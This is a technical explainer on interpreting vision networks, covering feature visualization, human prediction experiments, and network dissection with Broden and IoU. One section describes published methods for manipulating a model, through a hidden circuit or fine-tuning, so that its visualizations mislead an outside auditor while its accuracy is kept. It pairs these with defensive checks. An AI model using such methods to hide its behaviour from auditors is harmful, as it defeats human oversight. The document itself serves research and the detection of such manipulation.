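(DINO is a way to train a network without class labels.) The autoencoder was unnecessary for the convolutional networks and made results somewhat worse, but it was nearly essential for the transformers. MACO generated the images in both columns, so the failure in the left column can't be due to an inability to produce images that a transformer classifies correctly. The more likely cause is the choice to maximize units. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the failure to transformers mixing many features together in each unit, so that six units don't isolate what mattered for the answer.

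The 99% figure probably makes the latents look slightly better than they are. They come from the features that feed directly into the classifier's final layer, where a single latent may represent nearly a whole class. Generating an image for such a latent is similar to maximizing the class logit. The generated images also reproduced the top prediction better than the rest of the output. For the ViT, the cosine similarity between the logits of the photograph and the generated image was only 0.44, compared with 0.74 for ResNet-50 without the autoencoder.

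## Checking whether a generated image shows what the unit detects

*Feature Visualization* argues for generated images mainly on the grounds that they separate what causes a unit's activity from what merely accompanies it, such as the branch under a bird. But smoothness penalties, random transformations and learned generators also influence the picture. The search finds an image at which the unit's activation peaks, and this may reveal little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Even a faithful picture is useless if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. This last problem is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask people to predict a unit's activations and count how often they are right.

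### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network. Participants saw nine reference images that activate a GoogLeNet unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These references were either ImageNet photographs or images generated with the 2017 recipe and the channel objective. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly.

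The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with generated references and close to the chance level of 50% without any references, so the visualizations clearly contain useful information. But with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, participants were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster.

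A rough correction for guessing helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that a participant knows the answer on a fraction $q$ of the trials and tosses a coin on the rest. Their accuracy is then

$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 2p - 1.$$

An accuracy of 82% corresponds to knowing the answer 64% of the time, and 92% corresponds to 84%.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the presentation. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 64% for generated images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, as in the first experiment, accuracy was 72% for generated images and 91% for photographs. The result for photographs was about the same as in the first experiment, but the result for generated images was ten points lower, so I would put less weight on the earlier 82%.

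The second experiment also found no significant difference between people who knew convolutional networks and people who didn't. In the first, units that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones. This matters because critics had suspected that published visualizations come from unusually clear units.

Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, which is reasonable. But the task has another limitation. Someone who wrongly concludes that a bird unit responds to branches will still choose the right photograph whenever birds and branches appear together. The task is therefore unlikely to reveal the advantage that supporters of generated images claim for them.

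### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that depends on understanding what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a uniform colour. In one copy the square is placed where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it leaves the activation as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who mistakes a bird unit for a branch unit should tend to wrongly choose the copy with the visible branch.

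Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine generated images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four generated images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference was better than none, but the differences between the kinds were not significant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, measures the usefulness of an explanation by how much it raises people's rate of correct predictions. Generated images raised that rate by about 7 percentage points in this experiment, compared with roughly 30 in the main experiment of 2020.

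Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well as people who saw reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63% accuracy, and so does choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied patch. The two first authors answered every trial themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units they were close to chance or just above it.

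The square covers about a sixth of a typical 224-pixel input, so it may hide the bird and the branch together. A finer intervention might still reveal an advantage for generated images. But this is the most direct human test here of the idea that generated images show causes better than photographs do, and it does not support that idea.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had tuned the 2017 recipe. Newer networks could be easier to interpret, for example because they have more units and so might be less likely to store several features in one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task with two photographs to test 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.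 Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million images from the web. At least 63 crowd workers per network passed the quality checks, and 30 people judged each unit.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tuned the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network so that the visualizations activated their units to a similar degree. They generated no images for the two vision transformers because they found no accepted method for doing so.

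Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine networks. Neither more weights nor more training data helped, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Generated images were less helpful than photographs for every network, and they tended to be less helpful for networks that classify more accurately. They helped most for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, significantly more than for any other network except GoogLeNet, but still far less than photographs did.

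The most worrying result came when the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. Previously, the two photographs in each question had come from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. The researchers first moved to the 99th percentile of activations, where images still activate the unit more than almost all others do. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with generated references. They then tried the 95th and 85th percentiles using only photographs as references, and accuracy fell further.

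A polysemantic unit could produce such a drop if its strongest activations came from cats and its slightly weaker ones from cars. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. The harder questions therefore seem to be a fair test, but this doesn't quite rule out polysemanticity, because cats and cars can produce overlapping ranges of activation without creating separate peaks. Either way, anyone who reads a visualization as a description of the unit's whole behaviour is extrapolating from the top one percent. The units that people found easiest to interpret on the easy questions also did not reliably stay easy on the harder ones.

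All these experiments used images made with variants of the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues found that people predict better with MACO images than with the older kind, so newer methods may narrow the gap between generated images and photographs.

### Scores without human judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data, over 130,000 responses, so that others could develop automatic scores and compare them with human results. In their own analysis, two obvious candidates failed because units were not reliably easier for people when their activation was concentrated in one part of the map or when they were active on few images.

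*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead compares the meaning of a unit's example images. It uses a model to convert each image into a semantic representation, then calculates four scores from these representations. "Clarity" measures how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, and "polysemanticity" measures whether they contain several distinct meanings. The other two scores measure how similar concepts are to each other and how much repetition there is in a set of concepts. The paper checks clarity, polysemanticity and similarity against human judgements in user studies.

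Researchers can use such scores to sort thousands of units and find those that a person can probably interpret, but the scores don't show whether the interpretation is correct. For example, nine photographs of birds on branches have a clear theme, so the unit would get the same high score whether it responds to the birds or only to the branches.

### Circuits that make a visualization show anything

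The human experiments do not settle whether people misread good pictures or the pictures are misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examine the pictures in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first build networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its response to photographs.

Take two output units of GoogLeNet, one for feathers with activation $F$ and one for doughnuts with activation $D$. The aim is to build a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when someone visualizes it. This requires a small extra classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a visualization. The rest of the circuit is

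$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is a constant at least as large as $D$ and $F$ ever get.

Let $k = 100$, and suppose that a photograph of a feather gives $F = 30$ and $D = 2$. The extra classifier outputs 1, so $B = \max(0, 2 - 100) = 0$ and $C = \max(0, 30 + 100 - 100) = 30$. The new unit has an activation of 30, the same as the feather unit. When a visualization starts from noise, the classifier outputs 0, so $B = D$ and $C = \max(0, F - 100) = 0$. The new unit then copies the doughnut unit, and its gradient depends only on $D$.

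The method depends on how well $E$ can distinguish the two kinds of image. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to do this on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images and 472,500 images from different stages of visualization runs. It correctly classified 99.49% of new images. The task is easy because the search begins with noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph.

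They then put a copy of the circuit behind every output of GoogLeNet and shifted all the visualizations by 100 classes. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the doughnut unit with a single image-sized filter whose weights are the pixel values of the *Mona Lisa*. The gradient of the filter's output with respect to the image equals the filter's weights, so the search produces the *Mona Lisa*.

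Their other method needs no extra classifier. It exploits the fact that generated images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. If $y$ is the original output, the altered unit outputs

$$\bar{y} = y + \max(0,\; \bar{w} \cdot x + b).$$

The new filter $\bar w$ is a mixture of the original filter and a strong component at right angles to it. The constant $b$ is so negative that the added term is zero for every natural image. During a visualization, raising $y$ eventually pushes the added term above zero, and the strong component then dominates the picture. This change made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce almost the same image without affecting the network's accuracy.

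A company could use such tricks to hide what its model responds to from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be realistic. In their scenario, the attacker can change the model freely but cannot control the auditor's settings or starting noise. Their main point is that a model's correct behaviour on photographs places almost no constraint on its visualizations.

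### Changing the evidence by fine-tuning

The extra classifier is conspicuous to anyone who inspects the network's structure. An attacker can avoid this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of an existing network so that only its weights change. In outline, the training minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{photographs}}\,\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2}_{\text{keep the behaviour}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{L_{\text{deceive}}}_{\text{change the explanation}}.$$

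The first term of the training objective keeps accuracy about the same. The second can reward the network when a search from noise leads to a picture the attacker chose. The two goals hardly conflict, because the search passes through images unlike any photograph, where the first term doesn't restrict the gradient. Geirhos and colleagues cite *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva et al., 2024) as a demonstration that fine-tuning can manipulate visualizations.

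In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2024), Nanfack and several co-authors did the reverse, changing which photographs activate a unit most while leaving its visualization alone. This requires changing the unit's response to some photographs, but a unit's top examples are a tiny part of the collection, so the classifier's overall accuracy need not drop.

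One defence against these attacks is to compare the visualization with the dataset examples. If an attacker has changed only one of them, the two will disagree. Disagreement doesn't prove manipulation, since a polysemantic unit can produce it too. An attacker who expects the comparison can also try to change both so that they agree.

### Do generated images take the same path as photographs?

The fooling circuit processes generated images and photographs through different units. Few networks contain such a deliberate trick, but Geirhos and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in an ordinary GoogLeNet. If a visualization of the "cat" output shows what makes photographs of cats activate that output, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

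Their test works as follows for each layer:

1. Record the layer's activations for two photographs of the same class, and calculate the rank correlation between them. This compares the order of the values from lowest to highest. Call the average over many pairs $r_{\text{same}}$.
2. Do the same for photographs of different classes, to get $r_{\text{diff}}$.
3. Do the same for a photograph and a visualization of the same class, to get $r_{\text{vis}}$.
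4. Put the last value on a scale between the other two:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

If the three correlations are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, then $s = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25$. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class does.

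The researchers used ten random classes with ten visualizations each, because comparing all the classes would have taken about 1,800 years. The score was roughly zero in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the middle layers, a generated image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

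I think Geirhos and colleagues go too far in concluding that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their comparison appears to use every position of every activation map, and an image covered with cat faces will match a photograph of a single cat poorly at most positions, even if the network has a good cat-face unit. Low scores in the earliest layers are also unsurprising, because a visualization can show the right object in unusual colours and textures. But *Feature Visualization* describes units in the later middle layers as responding to parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should match a cat photograph better there than a picture of a pizza does. Finding no such advantage in so many layers is real evidence against the 2017 method, at least for output classes.

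VITAL would probably score higher, since it adjusts the image until the activations it produces in several layers match those of real images. But a high score would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the score measures something close to what VITAL optimizes.

### What the peak of a function reveals

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect search, no method based only on the most and least activating images can guarantee correct predictions.

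We can model a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization gives a user the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The user can then apply any rule, however sophisticated, to predict $f(x)$ for other images.

One rule always works to some extent. If the user predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, the error is never more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any unit $f$ and any rule, there is another unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least

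$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof constructs two functions that share their peaks and disagree in between. Suppose that the "image" is a single number $x$, with the lowest activation, 0, at $x = 0$ and the highest, 1, at $x = 1$. Let $f_1$ stay at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climb to 1. Let $f_2$ climb to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and then stay there. At $x = 0.5$ the first function is 0 and the second is 1. The user has the same information in both cases and has to make the same prediction, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches create ties for the highest and lowest points, but a very slight slope would remove the ties and change almost nothing else.)

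Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows about $f$ | Can they predict $f(x)$, even approximately? | Can they tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize error on some data | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
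| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The case with several inputs is the most instructive. Take an image of two pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compare the units

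$$f_1 = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2 = 1 - x_2.$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, and their minimum of 0 when the first is dark and the second is bright. But $f_1$ depends only on the first pixel and $f_2$ only on the second, so if both pixels are bright, $f_1$ is 1 and $f_2$ is 0. This is the same problem as in the example of the bird and the branch, but in units far simpler than any in a real classifier.

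The theorem rests on several assumptions, and they limit what it says about practice.

- It measures the error on the worst possible image. That image could be meaningless static, while users mostly care about photographs.
- It is about guarantees. For every unit that a rule reads correctly there is another that it reads wrongly, but ordinary training may rarely produce the second kind. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.
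- The user knows nothing about the training data. In the third row of the table, the network may have been trained on any data at all, whereas real users know that it was trained on ImageNet.
- The search has no penalties. For linear functions, a penalty on the image can make the peak reveal the weights, so regularizers may sometimes add information.

These assumptions also explain how the theorem can be true even though people who were shown generated reference images chose correctly 82% of the time. Participants chose between two photographs from the extremes of real units' activations, and they knew what photographs look like. A visualization can be useful in that setting even without a guarantee.

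Collecting more peaks doesn't solve the problem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ close by. The same is true of dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues think networks built to be simpler in specific ways would be more promising, and they offer tentative evidence. They started visualizations of 84 GoogLeNet units from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned at each step. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). However, a measure of the whole path's straightness showed no relationship with interpretability, so the result may not hold up.

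### Checks a user can run

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit and other evidence to confirm them. The easiest further check is to repeat the search from several random starts. A detail that appears in only one of the images may be an accident of that run. Agreement between the images is less informative, because different starts usually lead to the same peak even when a unit has others. Repeated runs also wouldn't expose the fooling circuit, since its classifier recognises the noise whatever the starting point. Starting from a photograph or switching to another method, such as MACO, is a stronger variation. The circuit's classifier may then classify the image as natural, unless the attacker trained it on that method too.

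A more informative check is to sort the photographs by the unit's activation and compare the visualization with random samples from the whole range, including the top, around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and the middle. If the visualization shows feathers, feathers should become rarer or less prominent as activation falls. If the photographs near the 95th percentile show something else entirely, "feathers" describes only the strongest activations.

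It is easy to see feathers everywhere once one expects them, so a blind test is better. A program can pick 20 pairs of photographs from different parts of the activation range, and the tester can write down which photograph in each pair should activate the unit more before looking at the activations. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The test can't separate features that always occur together in the collection, though covering or editing parts of the photographs helps with this. It also can't confirm a response to something that no photograph contains. If an attacker has changed only the few highest-ranking photographs, lower-ranking samples should still show the unit's normal behaviour.

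The path test requires more computation but no human judgement. For an output class, one can follow the four steps above. A unit inside the network has no class, so one can replace the same-class photographs with the unit's strongest dataset examples and the photographs of other classes with random ones, then look at the scores in the layers before the unit. A score near zero in all of these layers suggests that the image activates the unit by a route that photographs don't use, as a doughnut from the fooling circuit would.

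Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a visualization to be trustworthy. Real photographs pass automatically. If a unit responds only to branches, for example, photographs of birds on branches still pass, so a high score doesn't show which part of the image the unit responds to. The score is divided by the difference between $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$, which makes it unreliable in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. The researchers left out the few layers where that difference was below 0.01. Anyone who repeats the test should report the three correlations along with the score.

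## Scoring units against labelled image regions

Network dissection compares each unit's strongest activations with regions that people have already labelled in photographs, so nobody has to interpret a picture for every unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 in *Network Dissection*. Zhou and colleagues later described it at greater length and added experiments.

### The Broden dataset

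The probe dataset is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It combines five existing collections of annotated images. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) gives its size as over 60,000 images.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What the annotation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Marked pixels |
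| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Every pixel, by an automatic rule |

Zhou and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts, but the numbers in the table add up to 1,376. The difference of 179 probably comes from words that belong to two categories, such as "door", which can be an object in a room or a part of a car. Fong and Vedaldi's figures fit this explanation, since they count 682 concepts with pixel-level annotations, 179 fewer than the table's objects, parts, materials and colours combined.

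The five collections use different names for the same things, so the researchers merged synonyms. They also ignored position words such as "left" and "top" and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel marked "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

### From activation maps to a label

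The procedure for a unit $u$ is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the classifier and record the unit's activation map. This requires no training and no gradients.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all the maps, and find the threshold $T_u$ that only 0.5% of them exceed: $P(a_u > T_u) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. Each value sits at the centre of its receptive field.
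4. Call the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_u$ the active region, $M_u(x)$.
5. For every concept $c$, compare the active regions with the regions $L_c(x)$ that show the concept:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04. Otherwise the unit gets no label.
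7. Count the distinct concepts among the labels in the layer. Five lamp units add only one to this count.

Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels in total. The unit is active on 500 of them, annotators marked 1,000 as "lamp", and 300 pixels belong to both groups. The union has 500 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,200 pixels, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{300}{1{,}200} = 0.25.$$

This is a high score for the method. Among the example units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues show from three networks, the highest IoU is 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet-152. The best house unit there scores 0.142.

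An IoU of 0.25 can result from quite different kinds of error. Here 60% of the active region is lamp, but the unit is active on only 30% of the lamp pixels. A unit that was active on every lamp pixel and on three times as many other pixels would get the same score. An active region of 500 pixels placed without regard to lamps would contain about five lamp pixels, for an IoU of 0.003. The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore about twelve times the chance level for a concept of this size, but it still permits a great deal of mismatch.

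The formula sums over all the images before dividing, so a large lamp counts for more than a small one. It also leaves out every image with no annotation from the concept's category. Without this rule, a unit for stripes would lose points whenever it was active on a striped shirt in a photograph whose annotators marked only objects. But the rule works by category, so if annotators marked the cars in an image and ignored the lamps, a lamp unit still loses points for being active on the lamps.

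The low resolution of the maps is another source of error. In the last layers of VGG-16, the map has 14 × 14 values for an image 224 pixels wide, or one value for every 16 pixels of width, so even a unit that detected lamps perfectly couldn't trace the outline of a thin lamp stand. Zhou and colleagues add that a unit's preferred pattern may be off-centre in its receptive field, which would shift the active region by a few pixels.

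### What the fixed threshold rules out

Every unit is active on about 0.5% of the dataset, whatever it responds to. This limits the score for concepts that cover much more or much less than that. If the active region covers a fraction $a$ of the pixels and the concept covers a fraction $p$, the best possible overlap has one region lying wholly inside the other, so

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a, p)}{\max(a, p)}.$$

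With $a = 0.005$, the ceilings are:

| Share of pixels that show the concept | Highest possible IoU | Can a unit get the label? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.10 | Yes |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | No, it only reaches the cut-off |
| 20% | 0.025 | No |

A unit can go unlabelled even if its active region always lies inside a single concept. If the region covers 0.5% of the pixels at this threshold and the concept covers 20%, the IoU is only 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, which is too low for a label.

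These ceilings apply only if the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the images that enter the sums. That share can be higher because of the rule about categories. If a tenth of the images have texture annotations and all of a unit's activity falls in them, the unit is active on 5% of their pixels, and its ceiling for a texture that covers 20% of those pixels rises to 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The rule doesn't raise the ceilings for colours, since every pixel in every image has a colour name. The eleven colours cover 9% of the pixels each on average, so a common one could easily exceed 12.5%, and then no unit could get its label.

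Zhou and colleagues varied the share of positions counted as active from 0.25% to 4% in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. At looser thresholds, more units got labels for colours, textures and other general concepts. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the usual threshold, but "brown" was the best match for both at a looser one. They found fewer objects at thresholds tighter than 0.5%. They conclude that a tight threshold shows what is specific to each unit. This is reasonable, since a horse unit may well respond weakly to anything brown.

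Part of the effect is arithmetic, however. Moving the threshold from 0.5% to 4% raises the highest possible IoU for a colour that covers 20% of the pixels from 0.025 to 0.2, but lowers it for an object that covers 0.5% of them from 1 to 0.125. The threshold therefore helps to determine whether a layer appears to contain mostly object units or mostly colour units. The IoU cut-off matters less. Zhou and colleagues report that changing it alters the number of labelled units in every network but not the order of the networks, so comparisons between networks are safer than the counts themselves.

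### What raters thought of the labels

To check the labels, Zhou and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on scenes. People had already written short descriptions of every unit in its convolutional layers after looking at the image patches that activate the unit most. The researchers kept only the units whose descriptions other people had accepted as valid. For each unit, new raters saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted, together with either the human description or the dissection label. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing where it came from.

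| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| … for a colour or texture | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| … for an object, part or scene | 2 | 26 | 137 | 158 | 151 |
| Raters accept the human description | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Raters accept the dissection label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

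At conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the human descriptions. The gap was much wider for texture units (39% and 96%) than for object units (75% and 90%). In the first layer, where most units respond to colours and textures, Broden's vocabulary gave an acceptable label for only a minority of units.

The 71% is probably too high for the layer as a whole, because the test left out 62 of the 256 units, for which people had found no valid description. Raters also saw only the patches with the strongest activation, so a label they accepted may be wrong for weaker activations. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people had much more difficulty predicting a unit's behaviour at those weaker activations.

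### Labels by layer, architecture and training task

The human descriptions shift from colours and textures in the early layers to objects, parts and scenes in the later ones. Network dissection shows the same shift in all the architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared, which is some evidence that the labels measure something real. A unit that responds to the whole shape of a bus has to combine many simpler patterns, so we would expect to find it late in the network.

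Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of different architectures and found the most distinct concepts in ResNet-152, followed by DenseNet-161 (in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They infer that depth helps. But they acknowledge that the count also favours networks with many units, and the last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units while AlexNet's has 256. VGG-16 has the most distinct concepts per unit. Widening AlexNet's last layer from 256 to 768 units also produced many more distinct concepts with almost no change in accuracy, although going on to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little.

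The training task had a large effect on what units responded to. Training on scenes had an advantage over training on objects in other architectures as well as AlexNet, perhaps because a scene consists of many objects and recognising them helps to identify it. Zhou and colleagues also tested twelve networks trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as putting the pieces of an image back in order. These networks had many texture units but few object units. One that learned to add colour to grey images had almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input has no colour. Another, which learned to predict the sounds that accompany a video frame, had units for cars and heads, with IoUs of 0.063 and 0.061. Cars and people are common sources of sound, so these units may have helped with the task.

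Training AlexNet again from different random weights gave similar numbers of concepts. Object and part units began to appear after about 10,000 training steps with 256 images each. Some units changed their label during training. One switched from matching roads to matching cars, and another from roads to airplanes.

Fine-tuning a network on a new task also changes its units' labels. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their labels. In all but eight of the 117 units that changed, the old and new patterns had some similarity in shape, texture, colour or type of object. For example, one unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, which are a similar colour. Anyone who retrains a network therefore has to dissect it again, because many of the old labels may be out of date.

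### Are single units special?

The units of a layer are only one set of directions in its activation space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random combinations of units, in AlexNet and in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They found that the images that most strongly activated a random combination had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit. If this is right, labelling a unit "lamp" reveals little about how the network is organised, because almost any direction would have an equally good label.

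Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this with a random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation replaces the units with 256 mixtures of them. With two units and a rotation of 45 degrees, the mixtures are

$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $a_1$ responds to cats and $a_2$ to cars, then $b_1$ responds to both. No information is lost, since $a_1 = (b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $a_2 = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

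The researchers dissected the 256 mixtures the same way as the original units and found 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations, which left the mixtures closer to the original units, reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell in both, but more in the scene network, which had started with more.

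The rotation need not affect the classifier's accuracy. Write $f(x)$ for the layer's activations, $Q$ for the rotation and $g$ for the rest of the network. A network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before:

$$g\big(Q^\top (Q f(x))\big) = g(f(x)).$$

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from the rotated activations without the inverse rotation built in. They took a scene classifier with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze its convolutional layers, and reset and retrained its last three layers. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The later layers evidently didn't need units that match human concepts.

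Changes in training can have a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of distinct concepts. Zhou and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its activations as it learns.

Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between units and random directions because they judged a small number of top images by eye and didn't count how often each was meaningful. An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how this can mislead. The best "head" detector they found among the rotated directions had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit, because IoU takes the whole dataset into account. Both results are compatible with the impression in *Feature Visualization* that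 random directions often look interpretable, but less often than units do.

The rotation test shows that single units in these networks match Broden's concepts much more often than random directions do. It also shows that a network can be accurate without this property. The 80% figure needs some care because it counts only concepts above the cut-off. If ten units with an IoU of 0.05 had different labels, and the best match for each label had an IoU of 0.035 after rotation, the count would drop from ten to zero even though the overlap had fallen by less than a third.

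### Better directions than units

A random mixture of 256 units is a weak competitor, so the rotation test doesn't show that single units are the best directions to study. Fong and Vedaldi looked for better ones. For each of the 682 concepts with marked regions, they started with the active regions of all the units in a layer, using the same 0.5% threshold. They then learned a weight $w_u$ for each unit, so that the weighted sum predicts which pixels show the concept:

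$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_u w_u \, \mathbb{1}[A_u(x) > T_u]\Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the predicted region if this value is above one half.

On images not used to learn the weights, the combinations had a higher IoU on average than the best single unit, from the first layer onwards. For some colours, the IoU was up to four times as high. When the combinations included only the most important units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance peaked with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. So a unit labelled "car" may really detect cars and still carry only part of the layer's information about them.

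Fong and Vedaldi fitted each of these combinations to labelled examples of its concept, which gave the combinations an advantage. A good fit shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the classifier itself ever combines the units in this way.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for directions without concept labels. They recorded the activations of 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50, clustered the activations with K-means, and treated each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by the average similarity between the five images that activate it most. The cluster directions scored higher than both single units and the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They also scored higher than single units on less strongly activating images.

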